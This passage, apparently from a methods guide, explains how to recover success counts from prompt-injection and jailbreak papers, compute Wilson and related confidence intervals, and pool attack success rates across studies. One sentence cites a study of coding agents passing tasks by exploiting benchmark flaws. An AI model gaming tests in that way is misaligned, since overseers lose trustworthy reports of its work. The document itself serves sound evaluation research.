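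AutoInject's 12.59% fits 17 out of 135. The model completed 98.52% of user tasks under this attack, which fits 133 out of 135, and no other sample size up to 144 fits both figures. The banking part combines 16 user tasks with nine injected tasks each, so leaving out one user task would give 135 pairs. But averaging over groups of tasks or over repeated runs can also produce rates that match no count, so arithmetic alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

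The choice hardly matters for AutoInject, but it matters a lot for the 1.16% rate. If the count was 11 out of 949, the Wilson interval is 0.65% to 2.06%, which is less than a third as wide as the printed interval and describes a different set of tasks. Unless the researchers can clarify the sample size, an analyst should keep the wider interval or leave the rate out.

Two other rates in the same appendix, 23.0% and 36.6%, match no count out of the stated 80 pairs. The researchers explain that they took their results for those two attacks from an earlier publication, which may have used a different number of pairs.

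### Missing sample sizes and dropped trials

If a paper doesn't state $n$, the analyst can start with the size of its benchmark, though the actual $n$ may be smaller. For example, the AlpacaFarm benchmark has 805 samples, but *Meta-SecAlign* uses only 208 of them for the attack success rate, because the others contain no external data in which to hide an instruction. The analyst can then use the GRIM test to try each plausible $n$ and keep those that fit every rate from the same experiment, as with the 135 above. This works well when the paper prints several rates to two decimal places, but hardly at all when it gives only a few whole percentages.

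A printed standard error also gives the sample size, since $n=p(1-p)/\mathrm{SE}^2$, if the researchers calculated it with the binomial formula and not from the spread between runs. If several values of $n$ remain possible, the smallest is the safest to use because it gives the widest interval. If $n$ can't be narrowed down at all, the rate can appear in a table but shouldn't be included in a weighted average.

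Even a stated $n$ may or may not include trials that ended in a timeout or an unusable answer. *InjecAgent* (2024), a benchmark for prompt injection, reports one success rate over valid outputs and another over all test cases. In its basic setting, attacks on Qwen-7B succeeded in 87.4% of valid outputs. Fewer than half of the model's outputs were valid, so the attack success rate over all test cases must be below 43.7%.

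*MetaPI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for attacks that never reach the agent. With $S$ successes in $N$ attacks, of which $U$ demonstrably never reached the agent, the *net* rate is $S/N$ and the *effective* rate is $S/(N-U)$. Technical failures stay in both denominators and count as non-successes. The net rate measures how well the whole system resisted attack, while the effective rate is closer to measuring the model's own vulnerability. The two rates can differ greatly. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), for example, a software defect stopped 39 of 43 attack texts before delivery.

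When a paper reports $S$ successes in $V$ scored trials and mentions $M$ missing ones, the rate over all trials lies between two limits:

$$\frac{S}{V+M}\;\le\;\text{rate}\;\le\;\frac{S+M}{V+M}.$$

In *Learning to Inject*, the rates of six standard attacks on GPT-5-nano all fit 940 trials, and four of them don't fit the stated 949. If nine trials did drop out, the rate printed as 1.60% was 15 out of 940. The rate over all 949 trials would then be between 1.58%, if every missing trial was a failure, and 2.53%, if every one was a success. When an attack succeeds this rarely, nine missing trials could raise its rate by more than half.

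### Averages over categories and seeds

Success counts are easy to recover from *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026). Niloy and Rahaman tested seven models with five types of attack, using 50 prompts per type and one run per prompt. Under one of their judges, the overall rate was 27.0% of 1,750 trials, which fits either 472 or 473 successes. The rates for the seven models convert to counts that add up to 472, and the text gives the same number. Because the groups are all the same size, the average of their rates equals the overall rate.

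When groups are unequal in size, the average of their success rates can differ greatly from the overall success rate. AgentDojo's 949 pairs fall into groups of 560, 144, 140 and 105. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of the largest group, 50% of the second and 40% of each of the others. The average of the four rates is 35%, but the attack succeeded on 226 of 949 pairs, or 23.8%. Multiplying 35% by 949 would give 332 successes, which is 106 too many.

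If a paper prints the rate and size of every group, the analyst can rebuild each count and add them up. If it prints only the group sizes and the unweighted average of the group rates, the analyst can only bound the overall rate. The upper bound comes from placing as many successes as the average allows in the largest groups, and the lower bound from placing them in the smallest. For AgentDojo's groups, an average of 35% allows an overall rate from 17% to 65%. A range that wide is rarely worth pooling, so the average is better treated as a separate kind of rate.

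If a paper runs each of $n$ prompts $R$ times with different seeds and prints the mean percentage $P$, the total number of successes is about $RnP/100$. *Learning to Inject* also reports tests of AutoInject with some components removed, again with $n=144$. Three of these rates (36.57%, 90.51% and 97.69%) match no count out of 144, but they match 158, 391 and 422 out of 432, which is three times 144. Averages over three runs would produce these rates. The printed intervals use 144 trials, which is safer than using 432 because runs of the same prompt tend to have the same outcome. The coding sheet should record both the number of prompts and the number of runs.

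The standard deviation beside such a mean describes how much the runs differed, so it can't be used as the standard error from sampling prompts. Another experiment in the same paper tested whether attacks carry over to new tasks. Each run covered the same eight pairs, and the researchers report the mean and standard deviation over 15 runs (five starting pairs with three seeds each). Each mean summarizes 120 outcomes on only eight pairs, so the number of prompts to carry forward is eight.

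### Several tries at each prompt

*Meta-SecAlign* tried six versions of the attack on each of the 208 AlpacaFarm samples and counted a sample as a success if at least one version worked. The 95.7% is therefore 199 of 208 samples. Using $6\times208=1{,}248$ as the number of trials would make the interval far too narrow.

The count of samples does limit the success rate of a single try. If the researchers made all $k$ tries on each of $n$ prompts, and $x$ prompts succeeded at least once, then between $x$ and $kx$ tries succeeded. The average success rate per try is therefore between $x/(kn)$ and $x/n$, or between 16% and 96% in this example.

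Both ends of such a range can be realistic. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 60% rate with a budget of 90 tries could come from a 1% chance of success on each independent try. It could also come from an attack that always works on 60% of the prompts and never on the rest. The analyst should therefore keep the attempt budget with $x$ out of $n$.

### Rates read from a bar chart

Papers sometimes print the numbers behind a bar chart in an appendix, as *Learning to Inject* does for its chart of two competing attacks, so it is worth checking there before measuring the bars. If the numbers aren't printed, the reading error replaces $\delta$ in the formula for the range of counts. When bars can be read to within half a percentage point, the count behind a rate based on 50 prompts is still exactly recoverable, because the possible rates are two points apart. With 949 prompts, a bar that seems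 to show 34% fits any count from 318 to 327. The *Learning to Inject* appendix gives 34.04% for one such bar, which corresponds to 323 successes.

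## The Wilson score interval

An analyst who has recovered the number of successes $x$ and trials $n$ from a paper can calculate a confidence interval for its attack success rate. The Wald interval is a poor choice at low and high rates because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which may be far from the true rate. The Wilson interval instead calculates a separate standard error for each possible true rate.

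Wilson's *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (1927) introduced the method. Researchers at the time often wrote as if the true value lay within one standard error of their estimate with a probability of about two thirds. According to the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography* entry *Wilson, Edwin Bidwell* (2008), Wilson objected that a fixed true value can't have a probable location, and attached the probability to the interval instead. The entry credits him with having this idea before Jerzy Neyman, whose school developed it under the name "confidence interval".

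### Deriving the interval

If an attack's true success probability is $p$, its observed rate $\hat p=x/n$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The binomial distribution is close to a normal curve when $n$ is large, so $\hat p$ falls within $z=1.96$ standard errors of $p$ in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval contains every value of $p$ for which the observed rate meets this condition:

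$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Checking a single value of $p$ in this way is called a score test, and collecting all the values that pass is called inverting the test. The Wald interval comes from the same inequality with $\hat p$ in place of $p$ under the square root. This substitution makes the inequality easy to solve but causes the interval's problems near 0 and 100%.

To solve the inequality with $p$ under the root, square both sides and multiply out:

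$$\hat p^2-2\hat p\,p+p^2\le\frac{z^2}{n}p-\frac{z^2}{n}p^2.$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives a quadratic:

$$\left(1+\frac{z^2}{n}\right)p^2-\left(2\hat p+\frac{z^2}{n}\right)p+\hat p^2\le 0.$$

The left side is a parabola that opens upwards, so the inequality holds between its two roots. The quadratic formula gives those roots as

$$\frac{2\hat p+\frac{z^2}{n}\pm\sqrt{\left(2\hat p+\frac{z^2}{n}\right)^2-4\left(1+\frac{z^2}{n}\right)\hat p^2}}{2\left(1+\frac{z^2}{n}\right)}.$$

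Under the root, the two $4\hat p^2$ terms cancel, leaving $\frac{4z^2}{n}\left(\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}\right)$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the whole fraction by $n$ then gives

$$\text{centre}=\frac{n\hat p+z^2/2}{n+z^2},\qquad \text{half-width}=\frac{z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2/4}}{n+z^2}.$$

Replacing $\hat p$ with $x/n$ gives a version in terms of counts, which is easier to use by hand:

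$$\text{centre}=\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2},\qquad \text{half-width}=\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

At the 95% level, $z^2$ is about 3.84, so the centre of the interval is the success rate after adding 1.92 successes and 1.92 failures to the data.

### Why the centre moves towards one half

Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, write the centre as a weighted average of the observed rate and one half:

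$$\text{centre}=\hat p\left(\frac{n}{n+z^2}\right)+\frac12\left(\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}\right).$$

With 50 trials, one half gets 7% of the weight. With 500 trials, it gets less than 1%.

The shift happens because the standard error is largest at $p=0.5$ and shrinks towards 0 and 1. Suppose an attack succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, a rate of 90%. If the true rate were 80%, the standard error would be 5.7 percentage points, and the observed rate would be 1.8 standard errors away. If the true rate were 98%, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and the observed rate would be four standard errors away. The data are therefore compatible with 80% but not with 98%, even though 98% is closer to 90%. The Wald interval uses the same standard error in both directions and runs from 81.7% to 98.3%, so it wrongly excludes 80% and includes 98%.

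The same variance formula keeps the limits between 0 and 1. The left side of the quadratic equals $\hat p^2$ at $p=0$ and $(1-\hat p)^2$ at $p=1$, neither of which can be negative. At $p=\hat p$ it is zero or less, so one root lies in $[0, \hat p]$ and the other in $[\hat p, 1]$.

The Wilson interval also does better in the earlier example of ten trials with a true rate of 20%. It contains that rate whenever the attack succeeds four times or fewer, which happens with probability 96.7%, compared with the Wald interval's coverage of 88.6%.

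### Five invented papers

Suppose five papers, A to E, test the same attack with the same success criterion and count each response as one trial.

| Paper | Successes / trials | Rate | 95% Wilson interval | 95% Wald interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45/50 | 90% | 78.6% to 95.7% | 81.7% to 98.3% |
| B | 120/200 | 60% | 53.1% to 66.5% | 53.2% to 66.8% |
| C | 8/100 | 8% | 4.1% to 15.0% | 2.7% to 13.3% |
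| D | 156/520 | 30% | 26.2% to 34.1% | 26.1% to 33.9% |
| E | 0/40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 0% |

Papers A, B, C and E ran each prompt once. Paper D ran 104 prompts five times each, so its interval is valid only if repeated runs of a prompt are as independent as runs of different prompts.

For paper A, the centre is

$$\frac{45+1.92}{50+3.84}=0.871,$$

and the half-width is

$$\frac{1.96}{50+3.84}\sqrt{\frac{45\times5}{50}+0.96}=0.0364\times2.337=0.085.$$

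The interval is therefore 78.6% to 95.7%. It extends 11.4 points below the observed rate but only 5.7 points above it. The Wald calculation gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/50}=0.0424$ and an interval that extends 8.3 points on either side of the observed rate.

The two intervals for A are almost equally wide, at 17.0 points for Wilson and 16.6 for Wald, so the Wald interval's main defect here is its position. Agresti and Coull show that the Wilson interval is narrower than the Wald interval whenever the observed rate is between 15% and 85%, as it is for B and D.

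For paper E, the centre is $1.92/43.84=0.0438$. With $x=0$ the first term under the root vanishes, and the half-width is

$$\frac{1.96}{43.84}\sqrt{0.96}=0.0438.$$

For 0 successes in 40 attempts, the center and half-width of the 95% Wilson interval are equal, so the interval runs from 0% to 8.8%. The Wald standard error is $\sqrt{0\times1/40}=0$, which would imply that an attack that fails 40 times can never succeed.

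A shorter formula covers every paper with no successes. Setting $\hat p=0$ in the squared inequality gives $p^2\le z^2p(1-p)/n$. Dividing by $p$ and rearranging gives

$$p\le\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}.$$

If paper E's true rate were at this limit, 40 independent trials would all fail about 2.6% of the time, close to the 2.5% that a 95% interval should leave on each side. The formula also shows that a strong safety claim, such as an upper limit below 1%, requires at least 381 trials without a success. When every trial in a paper succeeds, the interval runs from $n/(n+z^2)$ to 100%.

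Zero counts also occur in published work on current models. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for coding tasks that AI agents had passed by exploiting a flaw in the benchmark, and confirmed none among 96 tasks that GPT-6 Astra had passed. They plot their rates with Wilson intervals, and the upper limit for 0 out of 96 is 3.8%, so the data can't rule out a true rate of one in 30.

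### Clopper–Pearson, Agresti–Coull and Jeffreys intervals

Three other intervals also require only $x$ and $n$.

The upper limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the value of $p$ at which $x$ or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the value at which $x$ or more successes would have that probability. Many textbooks call the interval "exact" because its coverage never falls below 95% when the trials are independent and share one success probability.

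The Agresti–Coull interval is the Wald interval calculated with the Wilson centre as the observed rate and $n+z^2$ as the number of trials. At the 95% level, this is almost the same as adding two successes and two failures to the data before calculating a Wald interval.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for $p$ chosen before seeing the data, and updates it using the data. The prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\tfrac12$, which favours values near 0 and 1. After $x$ successes in $n$ trials, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters $x+\tfrac12$ and $n-x+\tfrac12$, and the interval is its middle 95%. The lower limit is set to 0 if there are no successes, and the upper limit to 1 if there are no failures.

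| 95% interval | A: 45/50 | C: 8/100 | E: 0/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 81.7% to 98.3% | 2.7% to 13.3% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 78.6% to 95.7% | 4.1% to 15.0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Agresti–Coull | 78.2% to 96.1% | 3.9% to 15.2% | −1.7% to 10.4% |
| Jeffreys | 79.5% to 96.1% | 3.9% to 14.5% | 0% to 6.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 78.2% to 96.7% | 3.5% to 15.2% | 0% to 8.8% |

For papers B and D, all five methods agree to within half a percentage point, so the choice of method matters mainly for small samples and extreme rates. The Agresti–Coull interval can still go below zero, as it does for E. The Jeffreys upper limit for E is much lower than the others, which is a weakness.

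### Coverage with independent trials

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of these intervals, which is how often they contain the true rate. The Wald interval's coverage jumps unpredictably as the true rate changes. With 100 trials, it is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%.

Larger samples don't reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. If the true rate is 0.5%, coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. With one success, the interval's upper limit falls from 0.5006% to 0.4997%, so it no longer includes the true rate. One success has a probability of about 15%, which accounts for the drop. Rates this low are realistic for a well-defended model, so a researcher with nearly 600 prompts could still get a misleading Wald interval.

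Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues found such advice inadequate. With a true rate of 50% and 40 trials, both expected numbers are 20, but the coverage is only 91.9%.

The Wilson interval's coverage also fluctuates, because a count can take only whole values, but it usually stays closer to 95% than the Wald interval's. In large samples with at least one expected success, the Wilson interval's lowest coverage is about 92%, compared with 86% for the Wald interval. With at least ten expected successes, the lowest coverage is 93.8% for Wilson and 90.5% for Wald.

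Agresti and Coull calculated average coverage over all true rates from 0 to 100%, giving each rate equal weight.

| Trials | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.0% | 95.5% | 64.1% |
| 15 | 98.0% | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| 30 | 97.3% | 95.2% | 87.5% |
| 50 | 96.9% | 95.2% | 90.1% |
| 100 | 96.5% | 95.1% | 92.2% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, but it is wider than necessary for most of them. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless that guarantee is required. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 trials or fewer. For larger samples, they consider the Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull intervals comparable and recommend Agresti–Coull because it is the easiest to explain. In a published comment on their article, Agresti and Coull preferred the Wilson interval for statistical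 practice and their own for elementary teaching. Ease of explanation matters little when software calculates the interval, and Brown, Cai and DasGupta's *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002) found that the Agresti–Coull interval has the greatest expected length of the alternatives they compared. The Wilson interval is therefore the better default for pooling work.

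### Where Wilson coverage drops

The Wilson interval can contain the true rate less often than it should when that rate is very close to 0 or 100%. According to Agresti and Coull, its coverage falls to 83.5% for some true rates with ten trials and to 83.8% with 100. As the sample grows, the rates with poor coverage move closer to 0 and 100%, but the minimum coverage never rises above about 84%.

In a study with 40 trials, like paper E's, the Wilson interval starts at 0.44% if one trial succeeds. If the true rate is just below 0.44%, the interval contains it only when no trial succeeds, which happens in 84% of studies. In the other 16%, at least one trial succeeds and the whole interval lies above the true rate. These studies overstate the attack's success rate, which is a cautious error when assessing a defence but not when claiming that an attack works.

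Agresti and Coull argue that most people who use confidence intervals care about average performance over many problems, not the worst case. With 20 or more trials, Wilson coverage is below 90% for at most 1% of possible true rates. Their argument fits fairly well for a meta-analysis with dozens of separate intervals. But their average weights all rates from 0 to 100% equally, and papers on strong defences report many rates near zero, so the interval's low coverage there matters more in this field than the 1% suggests.

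Brown and colleagues correct a dip in the Wilson interval's coverage by replacing its lower limit with an approximation designed for rare events. They do this for one or two successes in samples under 50, and for one to three successes in larger samples. They treat the upper limit the same way when there are only a few failures. With one success, the new lower limit at the 95% level is $0.051/n$, which for 40 trials is 0.13% instead of 0.44%. The Jeffreys interval has a similar dip because its upper limit for zero successes is too low. Their modified version uses the Clopper–Pearson limit in that case, which raises paper E's upper limit from 6.0% to 8.8%.

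### Simulations for language model evaluations

Papers on language models often calculate error bars from the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a normal curve. When each outcome is a success or a failure, this produces the Wald interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests how well this interval works for small benchmarks.

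The study drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, it simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in total. The questions in each evaluation were independent and shared one success probability. For every evaluation, the study calculated several kinds of interval at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each contained the true rate. It repeated the experiment five times with new random seeds.

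Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull calculated for the same situation in 1998. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed outcomes, also contained the true value too rarely. If every observed trial failed, every resample consists of failures, so the bootstrap interval, like the Wald interval, contains only zero.

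The Wilson interval performed well at all four sizes, and so did a Bayesian interval whose prior treats all success rates as equally likely. The Clopper–Pearson interval was too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval for a single success rate. Their Bayesian interval uses a different prior from the Jeffreys interval, and for paper E it would be 0.06% to 8.6%. Because it leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability on each side, it excludes a true rate of zero even when no attack has succeeded. The Wilson interval includes zero in that case, which makes it easier to interpret for a defence that might be perfect.

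Bowyer and colleagues say the Wald interval works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they decline to name a size at which it becomes safe, since that depends on the context. The alternatives are about as easy to calculate and no worse in large samples. Sets of harmful prompts commonly have far fewer than thousands of items, so the warning about the Wald interval applies to much of the literature on attacks.

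Like the earlier calculations, the simulations are limited because they spread the true rates evenly over the whole range. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that were expected to do very well or very badly. Their Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the Wald interval in those simulations, even though its prior no longer matched the simulated rates.

### Why the Wilson interval suits published summaries

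The Wilson interval depends only on $x$ and $n$, so an analyst can calculate it the same way for every paper whose counts are recoverable, including the majority that report no interval.

The Wilson interval also gives usable limits at 0% and 100%. These rates are common in papers on attacks, because a strong defence may block every attempt in a small test and a strong attack may always work on an old model. An analyst who used Wald intervals would have to drop such results or treat them as infinitely precise.

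A printed Wilson interval can even reveal a missing sample size. In the quadratic above, the product of the two roots is $\hat p^2/(1+z^2/n)$. If a paper prints the rate $\hat p$ with limits $L$ and $U$, then

$$n=\frac{z^2LU}{\hat p^2-LU}.$$

Paper A's printed limits of 78.6% and 95.7% give $n=50.0$, and rounding allows only values between about 49.2 and 50.8. The method is much less precise for large samples. Paper D's limits, rounded to one decimal place, fit any sample size from about 360 to 970. When a paper reports no successes, the formula fails, but the upper limit alone gives $n=z^2(1-U)/U$.

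### What the interval leaves out

All the coverage figures above assume perfect labels. Suppose paper D used a judge with the error rates that Gao measured for the HarmBench classifier. The Rogan–Gladen formula would then correct D's reported 30% to a true rate of about 17%, nine percentage points below the lower Wilson limit.

The figures also assume independent trials, and D's repeated runs may not be independent. Clopper–Pearson would not restore any coverage lost to dependence, because its guarantee assumes the same binomial distribution. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals both fell short of the intended coverage.

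The intervals don't account for differences between papers. The intervals for A, B and D don't overlap, so these papers probably differ in their target models, prompts or judges.

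## Pooling proportions from separate papers

The quickest way to combine papers A to E is to add up their successes and trials and calculate one Wilson interval. Together they have 329 successes in 910 trials, a rate of 36.2%, and the interval runs from 33.1% to 39.3%. None of the five observed rates (90%, 60%, 8%, 30% and 0%) falls inside it.

### Adding the counts

Adding the counts treats all 910 trials as one experiment with a single success probability. The data don't fit that assumption. If the true rate were 36.2% in every paper, paper A should have had about 18 successes in its 50 trials. It had 45, about eight standard errors more than expected.

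The method also weights each paper by its number of trials. Paper D supplies 57% of the trials because it ran each of its 104 prompts five times. If it had run them ten times with the same success rate, the combined rate would have dropped to 33.9%, even with no new prompts or models tested.

Adding counts across papers can reverse a comparison. Suppose one paper tests two attacks, X and Y, on a weak model, where X succeeds in 160 of 200 trials (80%) and Y in 18 of 20 (90%). Another paper tests them on a strong model, where X succeeds in 2 of 20 (10%) and Y in 40 of 200 (20%). Y does better in both papers, but the combined rates are 74% for X and 26% for Y, because most of X's trials were on the weak model.

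### Weighted averages on the log-odds scale

A meta-analysis avoids this by calculating an estimate and a variance for each paper, then taking a weighted average of the estimates. *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions* (Lin and Xu, 2020) describes the usual two-step method for proportions, which converts each rate to another scale, then pools the converted values and turns the result back into a percentage.

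The conversion is necessary because precise estimates get more weight, and the estimated variance of a raw percentage shrinks to zero near 0% and 100%. Paper E would get infinite weight for its 0 out of 40. The most common alternative scale is the log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures:

$$y_i=\ln\frac{x_i}{n_i-x_i},\qquad v_i=\frac1{x_i}+\frac1{n_i-x_i}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the log-odds for paper $i$ and $v_i$ is its approximate sampling variance. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, lower rates have negative log-odds, and the scale has no upper or lower limit.

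Paper E's log-odds would be minus infinity, so the analyst adds 0.5 to both its successes and its failures, making them 0.5 and 40.5. *Miller (1978)*, a documentation page for the widely used R package metafor, describes this as acceptable when only a few papers have rates of 0% or 100%. The other four papers don't need the correction and keep their original counts.

The common-effect model assumes that all papers estimate one true rate. It gives each paper the weight $w_i=1/v_i$ and averages the log-odds:

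$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum w_iy_i}{\sum w_i}=\frac{-83.3}{169.6}=-0.491.$$

| Paper | Log-odds | Variance | Share of weight, common-effect | Share of weight, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (45/50) | 2.197 | 0.222 | 2.7% | 20.7% |
| B (120/200) | 0.405 | 0.021 | 28.3% | 23.7% |
| C (8/100) | −2.442 | 0.136 | 4.3% | 21.9% |
| D (156/520) | −0.847 | 0.009 | 64.4% | 23.9% |
| E (0/40) | −4.394 | 2.025 | 0.3% | 9.7% |

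Log-odds of −0.491 correspond to a rate of $1/(1+e^{0.491})=38.0\%$. The standard error of the log-odds is $1/\sqrt{169.6}=0.077$, which gives an interval of 34.5% to 41.6% for the rate. Converting to log-odds avoids the problem of infinite weight, but this interval is as misleadingly narrow as the one from adding the counts, because both assume a single true rate.

The log-odds scale also introduces a bias. Lin and Xu point out that the estimate and its variance both depend on the number of successes, so the two are correlated. For papers without a correction, the weight $1/v_i$ equals $n_i\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$, which is largest when the observed rate is 50%. Suppose two papers each run 100 trials of an attack whose true rate is 5%, and by chance they get 2 and 8 successes. The combined count is 10 out of 200, or 5%, but the log-odds method gives 6.0% because the paper with 8 successes gets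 nearly four times the weight. A bias of this size matters for attacks that rarely succeed, as in tests of strong defences.

### Measuring the variation between papers

Cochran's $Q$ tests whether the papers differ more than sampling error would explain. It adds up the squared distances from the common-effect mean, multiplied by the weights:

$$Q=\sum w_i(y_i-\hat\mu)^2=32.5+38.6+28.0+13.8+7.5=120.5.$$

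If all five papers had the same true rate, $Q$ would average about 4, the number of papers minus one, and would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time.

The statistic $I^2$ is the share of the observed variation that exceeds what sampling error alone would produce:

$$I^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}=\frac{120.5-4}{120.5}=97\%,$$

where $k$ is the number of papers. (If $Q$ is below $k-1$, $I^2$ is set to zero.)

$I^2$ depends on the papers' sample sizes as well as on how far apart their true rates are. With large samples, sampling error is small and even modest differences push $I^2$ towards 100%. In metafor's example, $I^2$ is 0% for four small studies (6 to 21 observations each) with rates from 17% to 48%. Barker, Migliavaca and colleagues (2021), in *Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews*, report that $I^2$ is usually high when medical researchers pool proportions,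 and that a high value doesn't necessarily mean the data are inconsistent. An analyst who pools attack success rates should therefore expect a high $I^2$ and look at the between-paper variance as well.

That variance, $\tau^2$, is the variance of the papers' true log-odds. The DerSimonian–Laird method estimates it from the amount by which $Q$ exceeds its expected value:

$$\hat\tau^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i-\sum w_i^2/\sum w_i}=\frac{116.5}{169.6-84.4}=1.37.$$

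The denominator converts the excess to the log-odds scale. The standard deviation is the square root of 1.37, or 1.17, so if the average were 50%, a paper one standard deviation above or below it on the log-odds scale would have a true rate of 76% or 24%.

### The random-effects mean and the prediction interval

A random-effects model adds $\hat\tau^2$ to each paper's own variance, so the weights become $w_i^*=1/(v_i+\hat\tau^2)$. Because $\hat\tau^2=1.37$ is far larger than the sampling variances of papers A to D, those four papers get similar weights, between 21% and 24%, and paper D no longer dominates. The mean log-odds is −0.613 with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{\sum w_i^*}=0.574$, so the pooled rate is 35.1%, with a 95% interval of 15.0% to 62.5%.

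This interval describes the centre of the distribution of true rates. The prediction interval describes where the true rate of a new, comparable paper is likely to fall, so it also has to include the variation between papers:

$$\hat\mu\pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}=-0.613\pm3.18\times1.30.$$

The multiplier 3.18 comes from the $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal curve and allows for the uncertainty in $\hat\tau^2$. The interval runs from about 1% to 97%, so the first five tests are almost no help in predicting how well the attack would work in a sixth.

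Barker and colleagues recommend reporting prediction intervals beside confidence intervals where possible. Omitting them would be a mistake for attack success rates, because a reader who sees only "35.1% (15.0% to 62.5%)" could easily take 62.5% as a ceiling for the next test, even though the prediction interval extends well above it.

Under the random-effects model, the pooled 35.1% is the median true rate, with half of comparable papers below it and half above. The mean true rate is about 38.2%. The two differ because converting log-odds to percentages compresses the ends of the scale, so the average of the log-odds doesn't convert to the average of the rates. For example, rates of 50% and 99% average 74.5%, but their average log-odds convert to 90.9%. The median and mean can be much further apart when the between-paper variance is large, so a report should state which one it gives.

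### Why five papers are too few to estimate the spread

The random-effects calculation treats the estimated between-paper variance, 1.37, as known, but five papers are too few to estimate it precisely. Even if each paper's true log-odds were known exactly, a 95% interval for the variance would run from 0.36 times to 8.3 times the estimate.

By the same logic as the Wilson interval, an interval for $\tau^2$ in papers A to E includes every value compatible with the observed variation. It runs from about 1.5 to 52. The DerSimonian–Laird estimate of 1.37 is just below it.

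The estimate is low because the method uses the common-effect weights. Papers B and D, which have fairly moderate rates, carry 93% of that weight, while A and E, which have the most extreme rates, carry 3% together. The Paule–Mandel method instead finds the $\tau^2$ at which the random-effects weights make the weighted sum of squares equal to $k-1$. It gives 5.54, four times as much, and lowers the pooled rate from 35.1% to 30.1%. Both methods are standard, and an analyst could have picked either one without considering the other.

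The Hartung–Knapp adjustment makes the confidence interval less dependent on this choice. It first compares the actual scatter of the papers with the scatter that the random-effects weights imply:

$$q=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum w_i^*(y_i-\hat\mu)^2.$$

If the estimate of $\tau^2$ is about right, $q$ should be near 1. For papers A to E, $q$ is 3.05 with the DerSimonian–Laird estimate. The adjustment multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt q$, which raises it from 0.574 to 1.002. It also replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.78, from a $t$ distribution with $k-1=4$ degrees of freedom. The interval becomes 3.2% to 89.7%. With the Paule–Mandel estimate, the adjusted interval is 2.0% to 89.9%, so the two methods now nearly agree.

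When papers happen to agree closely, $q$ can fall below 1, and the adjustment then reduces the standard error instead of increasing it. Some analysts therefore set $q$ to 1 in that case.

The interval from 3% to 90% is disappointingly wide, but it fairly reflects the uncertainty in an average estimated from five such different papers. The narrower interval of 15.0% to 62.5% relied on an estimate of the spread that the data didn't support.

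### The binomial mixed model

A binomial mixed model pools the counts in one step, without first converting each paper's rate to log-odds. It assumes that

$$x_i\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n_i,p_i),\qquad \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\mu+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

Each paper has its own true rate $p_i$, and fitting the model means finding the values of $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ that make the observed counts most likely. Paper E needs no correction, because the probability of 0 successes in 40 trials is $(1-p_E)^{40}$. The model also avoids the correlation between an estimate and its variance, because it doesn't require a separate variance estimate for each paper. Lin and Xu prefer such models, or their Bayesian equivalents, to the two-step method.

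For papers A to E, this model gives a pooled rate of about 25% and a between-paper variance of about 6. The 0.5 added in the two-step method fixed paper E's log-odds at −4.39, a rate of 1.2%. In the mixed model, E's true rate can be anywhere from practically zero to a few percent.

The added 0.5 is arbitrary, but it affects the result. Adding 0.25 instead would change the DerSimonian–Laird pooled rate from 35.1% to 37.5%. Leaving out E would raise it to 44.8%, so dropping papers with no successes is a bad way to avoid the problem.

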